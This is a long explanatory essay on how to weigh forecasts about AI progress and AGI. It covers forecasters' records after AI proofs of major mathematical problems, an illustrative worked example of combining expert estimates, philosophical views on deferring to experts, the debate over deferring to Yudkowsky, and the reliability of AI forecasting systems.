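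In September 2026, a model from OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations that describe how fluids move. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. By then AI had helped solve hundreds of other open problems.

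Almost no forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. Todd had given a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2027, and the median expert on the LEAP panel had given a 20% chance by 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035.

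Some forecasts sound similar but would need more than these proofs to come true. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The question requires the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge says he guided Claude to the right setting before it left him behind, so his proof might not count even after a journal publishes it.

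Most people who did expect something like this had a stake in AI. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who invests in AI companies, predicted it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". The LEAP panel members who dismissed Demis Hassabis's remark that Google DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem would have done better to give it some weight. One of the problems was solved about twenty months after his remark, though OpenAI was the first to solve it.

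Todd thinks he was wrong partly because he assumed that a model could excel at problems with known answers but still be poor at finding new ideas. Many AI researchers probably assumed the same. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted 32 milestones, and judged that on the whole they had got the pace "just right" up to 2022. But the profession's next famous forecast was wrong by nearly three decades.

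### Counts that make optimists look bad

Other scorekeepers have reached nearly the opposite verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that collects prominent public predictions about AI. In September 2026 it listed eleven, of which five were settled. One had come true and four had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists
- Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months of March 2025
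- Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The website's creators say they look for the "loudest" predictions, which are usually the boldest and so the most likely to fail. A collection of the loudest claims about what AI would never do might make sceptics look just as bad. The pass-or-fail grading also leaves out hedges and late or partial successes. Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce. Amodei was late, but by November 2026, about twenty months after his forecast, Infobae was reporting that Claude wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic itself.

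Even the one success is ambiguous. The website credits Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, because he disagreed about it with the researcher Paul Christiano. In 2022, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at 8%. Yudkowsky's estimate was closer, but it was also consistent with thinking AI probably wouldn't win.

A longer list, *2025 in AI predictions*, includes several failures of the same kind. For example, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, but a Millennium problem was solved less than nine months after his deadline, so his forecast was far closer than the median researcher's, which was 2054. The list also marks Gary Marcus as correct for predicting that no AI system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles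 Brundage by the end of 2025.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, makes a stronger challenge to Todd's count in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He accepts that AI has done very well on tests, but argues that the tests exaggerate what it can do at work. He cites data that OpenAI and Google published in late 2026 on how often their models succeed at tasks inside the companies.

At Google, the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it upwards to allow for ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. METR had expected some gap because it measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and someone who knows the code can be up to ten times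 as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

If the length of tasks AI could do at work doubled every four months, it would take only about twenty months to make up a 33-fold gap. But Naam finds that the figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based projections implied, so the gap was widening. Four months is a short period, and staff choose which tasks to give the models. If they give better models harder work, the success rate can stay low while the models become more useful. Even so, figures of nine and 16 minutes are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can already work unsupervised for days on most research.

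Whether forecasters underestimated AI progress depends on what they were forecasting, so Naam and Todd can both be right about their own measures. Most forecasters did underestimate METR's test results, but those results may be a weaker guide to ordinary work than many people assumed.

### Fast progress and slow effects

Richard Hanania, a political writer, separates the prediction that AI will get much better very quickly from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the people who made the first prediction have clearly been right, and is more puzzled as a result that growth and job losses have not followed. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will come slowly because people and organisations change slowly.

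Todd finds that he and most other forecasters correctly predicted no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026. Epoch AI's group expected about 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

Revenue is the exception. Epoch AI's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the three companies reached $30.4 billion. Businesses evidently found AI worth paying for much sooner than these forecasters expected. This is a real-world effect, though it is still too small to show up clearly in national statistics.

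### Did people with more at stake do worse?

Company leaders have the most to gain if people believe AGI is near, superforecasters have little to gain, and AI researchers are somewhere in between. By Todd's count, company leaders were also the most accurate, followed by researchers and then superforecasters. This is a problem for the practice of discounting forecasts in proportion to the forecaster's financial stake.

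But stakes do seem to predict the direction of people's errors. When AI company leaders were wrong, they had usually expected progress too soon, as Amodei, Altman and Musk did. Marcus's best-known recent error was to underestimate AI's progress in mathematics. Correcting for each person's interest would have improved both kinds of forecast, as long as the corrections were small.

One explanation for the leaders' accuracy is that they had seen unreleased models. If so, they should have done best on what models can do and worst on outcomes that depend on other people. Their records roughly fit this pattern. Altman's forecast about agents depended on employers, while Hassabis's was about research in his own laboratory. But Amodei was late on a forecast about writing code, which is central to his company's business. Epoch AI's volunteers also forecast test scores well without special access,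 so a careful reader of public information could apparently have known most of what mattered.

Rapid progress in AI probably also accounts for a good part of the current leaders' success as forecasters, because the field has hardly had a disappointing period since they founded their companies. Simon and Newell expected rapid progress, and their forecasts failed when it didn't come. More recently, Musk spent years predicting that fully self-driving cars were only a year or two away. The climate specialists in the tournament also knew more about their field than the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were further off.

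Luck is harder to measure. The outcomes Todd counts are not independent, because the same few models raised the scores on FrontierMath, wrote better code and brought in the revenue. His whole table may reflect only two or three separate surprises. Forecasters are also overconfident, so some will win by luck. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini describes asking his readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow that at most half could be right, whatever happened.

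### From test scores to AGI

A leader whose six-month forecasts have been accurate may still be no better than anyone else at forecasting AGI. Epoch AI compared people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 with people who expected it later, and the two groups' forecasts for 2025 were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

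Two people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away. An important part of their disagreement is how closely test scores track progress towards AGI. If both views predict a score of 40%, that result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't favour either view.

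Some results separate the two views better. For example, a listener might think there is a 30% chance that present methods will lead to AGI, and that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 has a 10% chance if those methods will lead to AGI and 2% if they won't. The proof would then raise the listener's estimate to about 68%. These numbers are invented, and a listener who thinks mathematics is a special case should choose a smaller ratio between the chances of a proof in the two cases.

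A computer can check a proof or run a program, so models can practise on huge numbers of problems and learn from the results. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability needed for the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond fields where a computer can check the answers, and that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics while still struggling with tasks such as planning a wedding.

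*Hurtling through 2026* compares its author's January 2026 predictions with AI's progress by August. AI was far ahead of her expectations in mathematics, and overall it was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She had given a 20% chance that AI could organise a wedding for 100 guests by the end of the year, including the venue, caterers and seating plan. By August it was nowhere near doing so, although plenty of people would pay for that, and she was unsure whether it could manage even a child's birthday party. She notes that she chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

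The listener should also count the absence of an AI-planned wedding as evidence. Assuming such a wedding had a 40% chance of happening by now if present methods lead to AGI, and a 10% chance otherwise, the chances of not seeing one were 60% and 90%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.67, which lowers the listener's estimate from 68% to about 59%. A listener who heard only about the proof, which received far more publicity, would be too confident.

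Todd's rule for company leaders is also hard to extend to AGI. If developments that leaders predict within six months take six to 18 months, those they predict within three years might take three to nine years, assuming the delay grows with the length of the forecast. If leaders are instead late by up to a year whatever they predict, those developments would take three to four years. The record of six-month forecasts fits both assumptions equally well. Simon's twenty-year forecast favours the longer delays, because after more than sixty years machines still cannot do every kind of work a person can.

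The first official forecast from a leading company will soon reach its target date. Redwood Research notes that in March 2025 Anthropic told the US government it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Among other things, such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Anthropic can point to the Riemann hypothesis for mathematics, but it will need comparable results in fields such as biology and engineering.

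The tournament's next large set of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have said by then that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI timelines with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the AI experts, only five of whom answered, put it at 9%. If Bostrom has said so by 2030, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the experts will have given that outcome 91% and the superforecasters 99%, a difference too small to show almost anything about which group was the better judge of AGI.

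## Weighing several experts together

After checking several experts' stakes, access and records, a listener still has to combine their forecasts into one estimate. Nobody has a tested formula for doing this with AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that too few forecasts have known outcomes to calibrate the methods. But a listener can write down each step and see which ones change the estimate.

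### A worked case

Suppose a listener hears four forecasts of AGI. All the people and numbers in this example are illustrative.

| | Head of a lab | Professor | Anonymous panel | Former lab employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 2 years | 20 years | 25% chance within 12 years, 50% within 25, 75% within 42 | 5 years |
| What counts as AGI | AI that can do the work of the lab's own researchers | AI that can do any work a person can, including physical work | AI that beats most professionals at nearly all desk work, at a competitive price | Same as the panel |
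| Stake | Shares, and a funding round next month | Thirty years spent on a rival approach | Little, since nobody knows who said what | No shares, but some standing as a critic of the lab |
| Access | Unreleased models | Published results | Mostly published results | Unreleased models, until a year ago |
| Cost of the statement | None, since investors like it | None, since colleagues agree | None | Gave up shares to speak freely |
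| Record | Past promises took one to three times as long as stated | Past events took as little as two-thirds of the predicted time | Similar panels have underestimated AI | No public predictions |

The listener needs a single event to forecast, so they choose the panel's definition of AGI. They then turn each forecast into a range, with a 25% chance that AGI comes earlier and a 25% chance that it comes later.

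- **Lab head, 4 to 12 years.** The record stretches two years to between two and six. The listener adds another two to six years for AI to master the rest of desk work and become cheap enough.
- **Professor, 10 to 30 years.** The professor says that physical work accounts for the last five of the 20 years, which leaves 15. Two-thirds of 15 is 10. The listener doubles 15 for the later end, in case AGI really does need an idea nobody has had yet.
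- **Panel, 8 to 28 years.** The listener takes a third off the dates of 12 and 42 years because similar panels have been too slow.
- **Former employee, 5 to 15 years.** Giving up the shares is good evidence of sincerity but doesn't show that five years is right. With no record to go on, the listener borrows the lab head's factor of one to three.

To find the chance of AGI within ten years, the listener spreads the middle 50% of each forecast evenly over its range. Ten years covers six of the eight years in the lab head's range, so that forecast gives 25% + 50% × 6/8, or 62.5%. The former employee's forecast gives 50%, the panel's 30% and the professor's 25%.

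The panel combines many people, so the listener gives it a weight of 40% and the others 20% each:

0.2 × 62.5% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% + 0.4 × 30% = 39.5%

If the first 25% in each forecast also builds up evenly from today, the same method gives a 20% chance within five years and 47% within twelve.

Another reasonable person could have made different choices:

| Change | Chance of AGI within ten years |
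|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Weight all four equally | 42% |
| Count the two lab insiders as one voice (10% each) and give the panel 60% | 34% |
| Favour the insiders (lab head 30%, former employee 40%, professor 10%, panel 20%) | 47% |
| Use only the panel | 30% |
| Leave the panel's dates as they were | 36% |
| Require physical work too, adding five years to every range | 22% |

The definition of AGI makes the largest difference, so a listener who is short of time should find out what each speaker means by the term before judging how honest the lab head is.

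### Four common errors

People often make one of four mistakes when they combine forecasts. Each has a recognisable sign.

| Error | How it shows | Effect in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting one side only | The listener can name the stakes only of people they disagree with | Accepting the professor's 20 years as exact lowers 40% to about 35% |
| Discounting the same bias twice | One fact justifies two adjustments | Stretching the lab head's date by up to three times again, because of the shares, also gives 35% |
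| Treating a motive as a refutation | The estimate falls because a biased person agreed with it | Counting the lab head's forecast as 0% gives 27%, though ignoring it altogether gives 34% |
| Averaging forecasts of different events | The listener averages the dates before comparing definitions | The four middle dates average 13 years, but for no event in particular |

The second mistake is easy to make. If the lab head's promises run late partly because the lab head wants to please investors, the track record already includes the effect of the shares. The listener should adjust for the shares separately only if there is reason to think they matter more now than before, such as next month's funding round.

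The average of 13 years is close to when the worked estimate passes 50%, but only because the lab head's easy definition and the professor's hard one happen to roughly cancel out.

### When does a second voice count?

An average can never be higher than the highest forecast in it. This makes sense if the experts have mostly seen the same evidence. But the philosopher Weatherson asks what a listener should believe after hearing probabilities from two experts, if the listener would have accepted either figure on its own. Suppose the listener starts at 50% and both experts say 70%. If the experts have the same evidence, the listener should still end up at 70%. If their evidence is entirely separate, each forecast multiplies the listener's odds by 7/3, which raises the probability to about 84%.

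Likelihood ratios work the same way. Suppose two executives both predict AGI within five years, and each prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the executives are independent, the combined ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which moves a listener from 30% to 49%. If one is echoing the other, the ratio stays at about 1.5 and the listener should move only to 39%. The error from wrongly assuming independence grows quickly with the number of executives. Treating ten who echo one another as independent would move the listener from 30% to 96%.

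Goldman thinks a second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is at least partly independent of the first. The second expert might have separate evidence, such as another lab's experiments, or might have checked the first expert's reasons for missed flaws and found none that held up. A small group of experts who work like this can outweigh a much larger group who don't. In Goldman's example, creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

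In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects Goldman's principle and gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. His main point is that followers choose whom to follow. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate this with his example of a weather forecaster. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record all repeat a prediction of a cold day, a newcomer to the city has more reason to pack a coat. Those people may know nothing about meteorology but still be good judges of meteorologists. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive for climate change. Even if most climate scientists rely on a few colleagues for their opinion, they are well placed to know which colleagues to rely on.

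In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett proposes a test for whether a follower's opinion adds evidence. He imagines a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' answers. Two of them, Beth and Chad, agree, but Chad copied from Beth. If Chad would have copied her whatever she wrote and however bad she was at logic, his answer adds nothing to hers. If he first checked that she was good at logic, it adds a little, unless the student already knew how good she was. By Barnett's test, Chad's answer adds nothing if someone who knew Beth's could have predicted his with certainty.

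Applied to AGI, Coady's and Goldman's views differ less than they might seem to. An investor who puts money into every AI company adds no support to a lab head's forecast by agreeing with it. A researcher who had offers from five labs and chose this one because its past forecasts were good adds some support, though less than someone with separate evidence would.

People's opinions can also fail to be independent when nobody copies anyone else. In another of Barnett's examples, one person judges the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, and millions of others judge it by how they strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time. When they disagree about a chicken, the millions together deserve no more weight than the one person, because they all use the same method. Similarly, thousands of forecasters who extend the same graph of AI test scores deserve little more weight than one.

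Sarma and colleagues describe expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, and say the signal is stronger because all of them have moved towards earlier dates. The methods seem a little less independent than that, since the people who answer surveys and trade in markets also read about the models. But the review also finds that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so they are unlikely to all be copying each other.

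### Can anyone rate the experts fairly?

The weights in the worked case were guesses. Many people would prefer to base them on each speaker's record, so that whoever has been right most often counts most. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) identifies a problem with rating people this way when they disagree about many things at once.

He starts with two friends who are equally good at judging horse races and who disagree about which horse won a close finish. Each should think the other is just as likely to be right. If one of them could be 70% confident in their own verdict every time, then after many such disagreements that friend would conclude that they were the better judge, with the disagreements as their only evidence.

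Elga concludes that people should weight an adviser's opinion by how likely they thought the adviser was to be right before they worked through the question themselves. This is easy enough in arithmetic, but much harder for Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann can set that dispute aside and ask how good Beth's judgement is in general. But they have also argued about whether people have souls and what part rights play in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions. If Ann also sets those disputes aside, too little of her moral outlook remains for her to have a definite opinion of Beth's judgement.

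People who disagree about AGI often also disagree about the related questions they would use to judge each other's reliability. Someone who expects AGI soon may trust the professor less for doubting that tests measure intelligence, or for thinking that a proof in mathematics is little evidence about other work. The professor would trust them less for believing the opposite. A listener with no opinion on any of these questions avoids this problem but has less basis for deciding whom to trust.

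Elga doesn't think people should ignore everyone outside their own camp. He says two people who share a good deal of common ground should give each other's opinions much more weight than most people do. Both camps can at least agree on whether a test score rose or a company met its revenue forecast, so an expert's record on such questions can settle part of that expert's rating.

### The argument over deferring to Yudkowsky

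One dispute over how to weigh experts concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky. By 2022 he was saying that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with ours, was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, put the chance of such a catastrophe this century at a few per cent. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

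Garfinkel drew his evidence mostly from Yudkowsky's record. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would probably build an AI that surpassed humans by around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers making the breakthrough with very little computing power, but progress since then has required enormous amounts of it.

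Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked bad predictions and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He thought this was fair because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes, but it means the essay can't be used to judge Yudkowsky's overall accuracy. Two of its six examples also have the problem Elga described. In them, Garfinkel criticises Yudkowsky for trusting certain arguments about AI risk too much, which counts against Yudkowsky only if the reader already thinks those arguments are weak. Garfinkel acknowledged that readers would have to judge this for themselves.

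Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that people who never make big claims have no failures to list, and that for anyone who breaks new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted people to correct for that and still give Yudkowsky's general view a lot of weight. If Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the ideas behind his research and everyone else gives them 10%, Ngo would halve the 90% and give the result a weight of 30%. The combined estimate is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or 20.5%, about twice the 10% a funder would use if they ignored Yudkowsky. Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a decision about grants in such an uncertain field.

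Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, answered that the exact probabilities can matter enormously. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to stop a pandemic from causing extinction matters in only one future in 10,000, compared with half of futures if the chance is 50%. A funder choosing between the two causes needs to know which figure is closer to the truth.

Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker is different from giving unusually accurate probabilities. He later wrote that he should have either dropped the essay's overall claim about deference or defended it more explicitly. His distinction holds up better than that claim. A listener can consider the dangers that someone like Yudkowsky raises, but get probabilities from people whose forecasting accuracy has been measured.

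### When to look at the arguments instead

In the worked case, the listener's estimate ranged from 30% to 47%, depending on the weights. If they would make the same decision at either figure, they can stop there. If the decision depends on the difference, adjusting the weights further won't help much, because every weight is partly a guess. Weighing speakers also stops being useful when the listener can't rate one without first taking a side on AGI. In both situations, the next step is to examine the arguments.

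A layperson can rarely settle the technical question, but can often find the step where the experts disagree. The lab head and the professor might agree that AI will keep improving at tasks whose answers a computer can check, but disagree about whether this will help with other tasks. The layperson can then ask each of them what result in the next year would change their mind. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set such triggers in advance, for example AI completing, without human help, software projects that take several weeks. If the professor can't name any result that would change their mind, their forecast of 20 years doesn't depend much on evidence.

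### AI systems as third parties

An AI forecasting system has no career or shares to protect, so it might seem ideal for weighing experts' opinions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that these systems are usually general models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with an extra program that guides them through the research. In one trial, a system from the company FutureSearch took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040.

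AI forecasting systems have improved fast. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with the best human forecasters. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 1.25 points per question, down from about 20 points a year earlier. The remaining gap could easily be due to chance. Hindustan Times reports that in September an AI system won the four-month Metaculus Cup for the first time.

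*Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, points out that parity means only that the results are statistically indistinguishable, and compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that sports databases and climate records can answer some ForecastBench questions, and that the systems may be copying prediction markets. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells human forecasts, but its evidence of copying, a correlation of 0.994 for an older model, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's own work.

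Forecasting AGI is also harder than most of what these contests test. AI forecasters are too new to have been tested properly over several years. They also have trouble with conditional questions, such as whether AGI would arrive later if governments restricted chips. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on these about a year ago, and that experts still rank them below the top human forecasters. AI forecasters also haven't been good at predicting AI itself. In early summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, and it solved one in September.

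AI forecasters aren't fully independent of the labs either. Most run on models from companies that benefit if people expect AGI soon, and those models have learned from the same public arguments as everyone else. If a model were biased towards early dates for AGI, tests on elections and oil prices would not reveal it. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues call for forecasters to be independent of the labs, but they disclose that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, under the direction of human researchers who checked and revised the text.

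A listener who wants to use these systems can ask several that run on different companies' models, and leave out the speakers' names so that the answers can't simply follow the most famous speaker's view. If all the systems give 35%, that is only slightly stronger evidence than one of them giving it. The systems will probably be more useful for short-range questions on which the experts disagree, such as whether AI will complete a several-week software project by next summer, because these are closer to the kind of forecast they have been shown to be able to make.
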